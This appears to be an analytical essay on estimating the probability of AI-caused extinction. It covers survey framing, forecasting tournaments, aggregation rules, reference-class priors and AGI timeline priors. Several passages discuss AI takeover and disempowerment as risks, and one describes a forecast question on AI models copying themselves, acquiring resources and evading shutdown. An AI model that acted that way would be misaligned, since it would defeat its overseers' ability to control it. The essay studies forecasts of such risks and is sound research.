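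We can judge the two answers by how long they imply humanity will last. If the risk stayed constant, a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 would mean that humanity could expect to last about another 1,500 years. A chance of 1 in 15 million would mean more than a billion years, which is longer than any animal species has existed. The risk need not be constant, and someone could reasonably believe that it is concentrated in this century. But a typical college graduate who saw the billion-year figure would probably not stand by the lower answer.

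The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result can't show which change mattered more. Separating their effects would require randomly assigning respondents to four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or "1 in X") and examples (common events or rare ones).

Grace and colleagues think that subject knowledge and quantitative training may make AI researchers less susceptible to this effect than the public, which is plausible. Experts can give small percentages, as some did in the outbreak survey by Parry and colleagues. But even a much weaker effect would matter. If the format moved experts only a sixth as far as the public on a logarithmic scale, a median of 5% would fall to about 0.5%. AI Impacts used percentages for all four of its questions about catastrophe, so the range from 37.8% to 51.4% does not reflect this uncertainty.

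Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and that the published numbers could be too high or too low.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts repeatedly about AI progress. One question in its first survey described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The question offered no scenario with less progress than the slow one. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher.

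A forum post from November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the slow scenario was close to artificial general intelligence. The critic worried that such a high minimum could anchor respondents, leading them to expect more progress than they otherwise would. One of the LEAP report's authors replied unofficially that panelists had to pick the scenario "best matching" events, so the slow one also covered anything slower. The author added that a short question can't include every possibility and that other LEAP questions cover a wider range. Some people had even complained that the slow scenario had already happened.

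The scenario no longer looks extreme, at least for software. Several of METR's estimates of the 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 were already close to eight hours, although METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs. The complaint could still be right, because a realistic scenario can also anchor people. With only one set of scenarios, neither the critic nor the institute can tell how strong the effect was. The institute could measure it by giving a random half of the panel a set that begins with stagnation. The report's author said that LEAP includes tests of framing and that results would follow.

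A separate objection led to a correction. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the question was what percentage of the *panel* would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A predicted share of votes is a different quantity from a probability:

expected share choosing "rapid" = P(rapid) × share choosing it if progress is rapid + P(not rapid) × share choosing it if progress is not rapid

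A panelist might give rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and a sixth to choose it even if it doesn't, because experts disagree about what counts as rapid. She therefore expects 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1/6, or 23%, of the panel to choose "rapid", so the published figure would be more than double her actual probability. The two figures are certain to match only if every panelist would choose the correct answer.

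The report's author defended the method on the grounds that the institute can reward forecasters for accurately predicting the panel's votes, but accepted that the report needed to explain it better. By early December 2025, the institute had reworded the result as a prediction that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

### A survey of people already concerned

In some surveys, the choice of respondents matters more than the question. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* reports answers that 59 people gave in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

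The closest AI Impacts question, with its limit of 100 years, had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The lowest answer from any of the 59 was also 5%, so the most optimistic person in the group gave the same answer as the typical AI researcher in 2023. Some of the gap may exist because the summit question covered extinction from any cause and because more than two years of AI progress separate the surveys, but most of it probably comes from who was surveyed. People rarely build a career around a risk they consider negligible, and according to the summit survey's write-up, its sample probably leans towards those who already think the danger deserves dedicated work.

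One commenter argued that the organisers had invited people from one cluster of opinion, given them memos by its prominent members, and then polled them. The person who ran the survey agreed that an event about existential risk selects for people who are worried about it, but thought the memos had less influence because many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

The standard error of the mean is about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 40%. That interval describes how much the average might vary across samples of people like those at the summit. Surveying another thousand such people would narrow the interval but would not correct for how the sample was selected.

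Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% and attributed most of the remaining risk to disempowerment. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The 25% therefore combines several outcomes, including some that respondents did not consider disastrous. It is poor evidence of how likely extinction is, though it is decent evidence of what this community believed when it was discussing where to direct its resources.

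### Separating wording, selection and belief

A rough equation shows what each kind of survey can establish:

average answer = average belief in the population + selection effect + wording effect

The selection effect is how far respondents' beliefs differ from those of the population the survey is meant to represent. The wording effect is how far the question moves respondents' answers away from their beliefs.

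AI Impacts randomly assigned different wordings, which makes the population and selection terms the same on average for every version. Any remaining difference, such as the 3.2 points between the control and broad versions, comes from the wording. But the experiment measures only the difference between two wording effects, so if both versions push answers up by 10 points, the measured difference will be zero.

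Asking several groups the same question in the same words shows how much the groups differ, but not whether the more worried group knows more or was worried to begin with. Comparing respondents with non-respondents detects selection only as far as public facts about people predict their opinions. Repeating a survey can reveal a change in belief if the wording and the mix of respondents stay the same. The AI Impacts results for 2022 and 2023 suggest that even then researchers should track more than one question.

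A survey can also avoid asking for a number. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports a survey of 111 national security professionals, 93% of whom had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The institute ran the survey in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, a group that has called for a pause in AI development. According to the press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% felt that the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. This question removes the percentage scale but adds a second unknown, the respondent's threshold. A respondent with a risk estimate of 2% and a threshold of 1% gives the same answer as one with an estimate of 60% and a threshold of 50%.

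None of these designs isolates what respondents believe. Researchers could get closer by asking each person the same question in several formats, pointing out any contradictions and letting them settle on an answer. Someone who had answered both "5%" and "1 in 15 million" would have to decide which they meant, or give a third number. Some respondents might find that they had no particular probability in mind for the wording to distort.

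## Forecasting tournaments: who is asked and how answers are combined

Survey respondents usually answer quickly and lose nothing if they are wrong. In a forecasting tournament, people work on the questions for weeks or months, explain their reasoning to one another and can earn money for doing well. The largest tournament on AI risk barely reduced disagreement, which suggests that hasty answers and unfamiliar arguments were not the main cause. Anyone who wants a single number from the tournament therefore has to decide whose forecasts to count and how to combine them.

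### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. The tournament had 172 questions and four stages, during which participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their answers.

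Nobody can pay forecasters for being right about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, instead offered bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The AI figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on a follow-up project. The experts for those figures are AI specialists.

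| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The medians also don't show how widely individual estimates varied. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

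People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. There would be little reason for this if the dispute were only about AI. Participants seem to have started with a general view of how fragile civilisation is and applied it to each threat.

### Why debate changed so little

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully sifting the evidence, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they risked less embarrassment. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These participants also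 overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

However, Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that people who hear the same arguments will converge. In terms of odds, it says

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

An expert at 3% and a superforecaster at 0.38% have odds that differ by a factor of about eight. If both accept an argument that doubles the odds, they move to 5.8% and 0.76%, and their odds still differ by the same factor. To converge, they need something else, such as a fact that only one of them knows, or a willingness to treat the other's disagreement as evidence. In a tournament of well-informed people, that disagreement should have had some effect, unless each side had already decided that the other's judgement on this subject was poor.

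Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave more practical reasons. One said that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Others blamed written comment threads, anonymous teammates and the effort required. One suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. If these were the main obstacles, a smaller project with more conversation should have produced more agreement.

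The institute tried this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. They found the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and through the effective altruism community, a movement that aims to do the most good and in which many people regard AI as a leading threat. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Moderators ran about 35 video calls, each an hour long, between sceptics and concerned participants.

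Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

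In a survey at the end, each group summarised the other's best arguments well. Misunderstanding therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause of their disagreement, though Rosenberg and colleagues say there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

### The search for questions that would change minds

The participants' main job was to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four questions that were developed in more detail.

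For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if it were. Rosenberg and colleagues could calculate the forecast after a "no" from these estimates because the two possible forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to the current one.

The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the median pair for this question, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

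| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Current forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Probability of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% |
| Forecast after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Forecast after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% |

A "yes" would widen the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's probabilities of a "yes" into one figure, 22%, to weight these outcomes. They report an expected gap of 21.5 points, a reduction of 5.35%. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. A plain weighted average of the two gaps is 21.7 points, a slightly smaller reduction.

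The expected reduction comes almost entirely from using 22% instead of Yael's 31.5%. By Yael's probabilities, her expected future forecast equals her current one, and the gap shouldn't shrink. The question would bring the pair together mainly if the dangerous abilities fail to appear and Yael becomes less worried.

A better question may exist, but there is reason to doubt that it would be much better. The Forecasting Research Institute points out in its summary of the project that if a single question could be expected to resolve most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

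These conditional forecasts are also rough. The concerned group was asked what their forecast would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median answer was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version, compared with their original 25%. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, but shortly afterwards policy developments led some of them to lower theirs.

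### Different priors or different readings of the evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups began with different priors and then received little new evidence. The participants' numbers allow a partial check. The Bayes factor someone assigns to an event is their odds after it divided by their odds before it. For a "yes" on the METR question, this factor is 1.1 for Blake and 1.5 for Yael, so both would update in the same direction, but not by much. Their starting odds differ by a factor of about 150, so for this pair and this question, the disagreement comes almost entirely from their priors.

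The groups read some other evidence very differently. If at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue intended goals, halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics would learn most from seeing superforecasters become more worried. Each group expected to learn more from a change of mind among people like themselves. Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would, on average, widen the gap between the groups.

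But this difference in how the groups read the evidence depends on a prior about whose judgement is reliable. The groups also differed over which kinds of argument to trust. Sceptics doubted that long chains of theoretical reasoning predict much, and usually expected the world to change slowly. Concerned participants put more weight on theory and started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. These differences determine how strongly a given fact counts, so one can't neatly divide the disagreement into priors and evidence.

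Bridging the gap between 0.12% and 20% would take strong evidence, because it means multiplying the odds by about 200. The event in the study that would move the median sceptic most was the one-hour version of the pair of deadly AI incidents, which would raise the forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%, a factor of 13. Two independent pieces of evidence that strong would multiply the odds by about 170 and nearly close the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants how they would respond to several surprising events together, so the modest effect of any single question doesn't show that the sceptics can't be persuaded.

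Much of the dispute is also about timing. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of bad outcomes too, including AI halving the human population or making people's lives much worse.

| When a bad outcome from AI occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
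|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

These are medians, so the rows don't add up exactly. Over a thousand years, the two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.3, but for an existential catastrophe by 2100 they differ by a factor of more than 160. The choice of date and definition therefore greatly affects how divided the groups appear.

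### What the first results show about accuracy

One way to choose between priors is to compare forecasters' past accuracy. In September 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant.

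Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
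| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' tendency to expect faster change made their forecasts more accurate here but less accurate on climate technology. They predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

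Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited both formulas. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that someone can predict a sharp break with the past.

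Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. The most accurate quarter of participants was not reliably more or less worried than the rest, so a reader who trusts only the best forecasters still doesn't know which prior to adopt.

The AI questions alone favour the experts. If each group's forecasts are treated as a hypothesis, the olympiad result gives a Bayes factor of 8.6/2.3, or 3.7, in the experts' favour. Multiplying the factors for all four outcomes gives about 65. That would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent, but all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. The outcomes are also evidence only about how fast AI progresses, which is one part of an extinction forecast. The sceptics in the follow-up project expected very capable AI this century and still put the risk of catastrophe near 0.1%.

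Even the final outcome might not show which group's estimate was better. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1.03 (0.9962/0.97). For the follow-up groups, whose estimates were 0.12% and 20%, the absence of a catastrophe would favour the lower estimate by a factor of 1.25.

Intermediate events can provide more evidence about which group forecasts better. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1. As with the AI benchmarks, someone would still have to judge how strongly accuracy on that question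 predicts accuracy on extinction.

The institute is also testing whether skill at predicting other participants' views is an early sign of reliability. Participants who did better on this measure gave lower estimates of every risk. But predicting people's views is different from predicting what AI will do, so the measure might not identify a minority who were right about AI.

### Three ways to combine forecasts

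If track records can't select the best forecaster, one can combine everyone's answers. The formula for doing so is an aggregation rule, and three are common. For forecasts p₁ to pₙ, the arithmetic mean is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle forecast when they are in order, or the average of the middle two if their number is even. For the geometric mean of odds, one converts each forecast to odds, o = p/(1 − p), and calculates

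O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The combined probability is then O/(1 + O). This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

Suppose five people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 14.8%, the median is 3% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.7%. The table shows how these results change when the forecasts change.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
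|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 14.8% | 3% | 3.7% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 22.8% | 3% | 5.6% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a billion | 14.8% | 3% | 0.24% |
| Two more people join, both at 20% | 16.3% | 20% | 6.1% |
| Two more people join, both at 0.1% | 10.6% | 1% | 1.3% |

One argument for the arithmetic mean is that it follows from the laws of probability if exactly one of the five people has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that person. Here it is 14.8%. Also, if people forecast extinction from AI and extinction from other causes separately, the two means sum to the mean of their totals, which is not generally true of the other rules. But the two highest forecasts supply 70 of the 74.1 percentage points in the sum, and forecasting one in a billion has almost the same effect on the result as forecasting one in a thousand.

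The median protects against mistakes and exaggeration, since one absurd answer can't move it far. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the accuracy study, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts. This is a good reason to combine forecasts, though it doesn't show that the median is the best rule for probabilities far below 1%. The median's weakness is that it doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are. If the two highest forecasts in the example were 4% and 5% instead of 20% and 50%, the median would still be 3%, although nobody would then think a catastrophe likely.

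The geometric mean of odds gives equal weight to equal ratios, so the difference between odds of 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 100 counts as much as that between 1 to 10 and 1 to 1. This makes sense if forecasters are all estimating the same quantity and tend to be wrong by a multiple. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether forecasts are updated by Bayes' rule before or after they are combined. If all five people see new evidence that multiplies the odds by four, the result is 13.2% in either order. The order doesn't affect the median either, but the arithmetic mean is 29% if the forecasts are updated first and 41% if they are combined first.

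The drawback is that very small answers strongly influence the result. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, and some tournament participants did answer zero. Very small answers may also be the least reliable, since changing the response format shifted college graduates' forecasts by a factor of several hundred thousand.

The rule for combining forecasts hardly matters when they are close together. Rosenberg and colleagues combined Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% for the METR question using the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.2%, while the arithmetic mean would have given 23.3%. The pair's forecasts of catastrophe, 0.20% and 22.9%, are much further apart, and the same two rules give 2.4% and 11.6%. The rule can also determine whether the combined forecast rises or falls over time. Over the eight weeks of the follow-up project, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% while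 their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Analysts who average the outputs of several models must also choose a rule.

If two forecasters both say 20%, all three rules give 20%, which is correct if they have seen the same evidence. But if they began with the same prior of 5% and each found independent evidence that raised it to 20%, the combined answer should be 54%, because each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 4.75. If their shared prior was 50% and independent evidence lowered each of them to 20%, the combined answer should be 5.9%. When the evidence is independent, the correct answer therefore depends on a prior that neither forecaster reported.

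### Equal votes and the mix of participants

Each rule, in its usual form, gives everyone the same weight, so how much influence each opinion has depends on who is recruited. In the five-person example, adding two people can change the median to anything from 1% to 20% without any of the original five changing their mind.

At the end of the follow-up project, the arithmetic mean for all 22 participants was about 12%. With the same average views in each group, it would have been about 6% if a quarter of the participants had been concerned about AI instead of half, and 18% if three quarters had been. The median was 2.2%, which no participant had given; it is the midpoint between the highest sceptic (2%) and the lowest concerned participant (2.4%). Rosenberg and colleagues chose equal groups to study disagreement, and they report the groups separately. Any combined figure depends on that even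 split, which doesn't reflect how common each view is among informed people.

The 2022 tournament raises the same problem less visibly. Superforecasters outnumbered AI specialists by more than two to one, so a pooled median would be closer to the superforecasters' view than if the two groups were weighted equally. The organisers also advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. According to a passage from the full report, quoted by a commenter under the institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Another commenter gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical even of those who signed up.

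Superforecasters earned the title mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about two years. Assuming that little will change often works well on such questions, but it may or may not work well for AI. Choosing superforecasters for their record therefore also favours a particular kind of prior, as does recruiting experts from a community that formed partly around concern about existential risk.

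Adding more people from the same circle helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them reduces the error about as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 11 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Nobody knows the actual correlation for AI risk, but people who read the same essays and trust the same researchers probably share many of their errors.

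Unequal weights would need their own justification. Short-run accuracy provides little basis for them, because it differed only slightly between groups and had no clear relation to long-run beliefs. Weighting by knowledge of AI would move the combined estimate towards 3%, and weighting by general forecasting record would move it towards 0.38%. The institute has published the tournament's individual forecasts, so readers can recalculate the result with their own weights.

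## Reference classes and projections: estimates with no past cases to count

Tournament forecasters mostly chose their starting points in private. Other researchers have tried to derive theirs openly, by borrowing base rates from other events, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument, or extending a trend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, notes that no standard method exists for calculating the probability of an existential catastrophe. Each estimate therefore depends heavily on its author's choices.

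### Base rates borrowed from other events

A reference class is a set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. An insurer can use accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past human extinctions to count, so an analyst estimating extinction risk has to use cases of something else.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) collects such cases for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that exceeds human abilities. They give a prior probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AGI causes human extinction by 2070, depending on how one interprets and combines them. The table shows the averages within each class for a 50-year period.

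| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species that meet a newly capable species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Incidents involving current AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Weighted average of the classes | 3.75% | 0.03% |

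The two overall averages differ by a factor of more than 100, although they use the same estimates and weights. Freitas-Groff set the weights by judgement, giving the most weight to the first class and the second most to known extinction threats. The geometric mean for AI incidents is higher than the largest estimate in that class (0.10%), so one entry must be wrong.

Choices within a reference class matter as much as the choice of class. Half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived, but Freitas-Groff knew of no other ape that had caused an extinction. Dividing the 50% by the eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing it by about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. Counting genera (groups of related species) instead, 67% of megafauna genera disappeared and there are four genera of great ape, which gives 16.8%. These results differ by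 a factor of 150 because of what the analyst counts as an intelligent newcomer, and more data on megafauna extinctions would not settle that choice.

A reader of the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested that other human species were a closer match for our position than mammoths were. Freitas-Groff replied that perhaps one of about 18 species in the genus *Homo* had died out because of modern humans, but found the evidence too unclear to add a number.

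The estimate based on the class of inventions uses a prior in the strict sense. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff started from the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), and updated it on zero extinctions. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimated risk is 0.5/(n + 1). This formula gives the low end of the published range, 0.6%, for about 80 inventions and the high end, 6.3%, for about seven. An analyst who lists broad categories of invention will therefore get a risk about ten times higher than one who lists inventions individually. Starting from the uniform prior would nearly double both figures.

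Critics call such disputes "reference-class tennis", because each side can always find a class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. The second point is persuasive, because someone must use either the animal extinctions or the inventions to reach an estimate of several percent, while someone who thinks of AI as one more alleged extinction threat will end up below 0.1%.

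The analysis also gives a prior, ranging from 5% to 60%, for the share of resources now available to humans that AGI might control. People might still direct what the AI does with those resources, so this is not a probability of disaster. Freitas-Groff thinks existential risk, which includes humanity permanently losing control of its future, should fall somewhere between the two sets of figures.

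### Whether any reference class is close enough

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that none of these classes is suitable. The main uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it, and animal extinctions aren't evidence about either. They accept that the problem is a matter of degree. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data are used, which an insurer can tolerate, and forecasts of political events are less reliable. They consider estimates of extinction from AI far less reliable still.

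Researchers can quantify the risk of some rare catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and a physical model relates the energy of an impact to its frequency, so they can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. There is no comparable model for technological progress and government.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that we cannot tell from a forecaster's track record whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that they never answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under the usual logarithmic rule. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe mostly reflect the priors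 people had when they joined the forecasting community. The tournament results are consistent with this, since months of debate changed few minds.

The usual reply is that decisions need some probability, whether or not anyone writes it down. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) writes that if we care about the future and try to influence it, our actions will often express "bets" about it even without explicit forecasts. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that a government values at $100 trillion. It is worth buying if the risk is above 0.02%. A government that refuses to estimate the risk must still decide whether to buy the safeguard, and by this reasoning it acts as if the risk were above or below that figure.

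In this example, nearly all of Freitas-Groff's range supports buying the safeguard, so the choice of reference class hardly matters. If the safeguard cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 2%, and the decision would depend on whether one used asteroids or mammoths as the reference class.

The reply shows that a government can't avoid making a judgement, but not that any particular number is trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is mainly about legitimacy. They don't object to companies using forecasts privately, but think a government that imposes burdens on people owes them a justification they can examine. A range of priors, with the decision each one supports, comes closer to such a justification than a single percentage.

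### Starting high or starting low

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether it needs to raise or lower their estimate of the risk. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel notes that some people who worry about AI ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. Asking this implies a starting probability not far from 50%, which evidence would have to lower. Others, including Garfinkel, implicitly start with a low probability and wait for arguments to raise it.

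Suppose the available arguments are worth a Bayes factor of 5 in one direction or the other. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate of the risk ends at 83% or 17%, while someone who starts at 1% ends at 4.8% or 0.2%. The first person's lower estimate is still more than three times the second person's higher one.

Garfinkel also explains why people may worry most about the risks they understand least. In the example, two slot machines each have a 10% chance of always paying and a 90% chance of never paying. The first has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer and will probably learn that it never pays. The second has no markings, so the player's estimate stays at 10%. Climate change resembles the first machine, because researchers can draw on tested models and historical data, while AI resembles the second. It can be reasonable to worry more about AI today while expecting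 that better evidence would probably reduce the worry.

The argument depends on the 10%. One commenter objected that it was far too high for any danger that merely sounds plausible at first. If 99 in 100 such dangers turned out to carry a 1% risk and the other one was certain to kill everyone, the right starting figure would be about 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant the 10% only for the handful of most plausible risks. Another commenter thought that for a technology more powerful than humans, even 50% might not be unreasonable. None of them had a way to test these figures.

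### Davidson's prior on when AGI arrives

An estimate of AI risk by a certain date also depends on when dangerous AI could exist. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to make a reasonable starting estimate of that timing from very little information. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In the model, each year since the founding of AI research at Dartmouth in 1956 counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

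The simplest version uses Laplace's uniform prior on that chance. It gives a 20% probability of AGI by 2036, but it implies that researchers in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years. Davidson therefore replaces the uniform prior with one that gives early success a low probability.

Two numbers define the new prior. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of "virtual successes" controls how quickly failures reduce that chance. With one virtual success, the prior is Beta(1, N − 1), and after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n). The chance of another failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). When one multiplies these chances over the next m years, most of the terms cancel, leaving

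P(AGI within m years) = m / (N + n + m − 1)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, and 16 remained until the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the answer is 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%. The last column below applies the same formula at the end of 2026, assuming no AGI by then.

| First-trial probability | Chance per year after 64 failures | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
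|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 in 66 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1 in 164 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1 in 364 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Beta(1, N − 1) has an effective sample size of N. Davidson's preferred prior therefore carries the weight of 300 observations, compared with 64 real ones, so six decades without AGI lower its yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson points out that anyone in this framework who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

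Davidson bases the first-trial probability on four reference classes. Technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build suggest anything from 1/3000 to 1/50. Inventions that transformed work and society suggest less than 1/130. A count of the transformative technologies scientists are now pursuing suggests less than 1/100, since a higher probability would imply that an implausible number of them arrive each decade. Notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least relevant to AGI. The class he considers most relevant rests on 11 successful projects and omits failures, though he tries to adjust for this.

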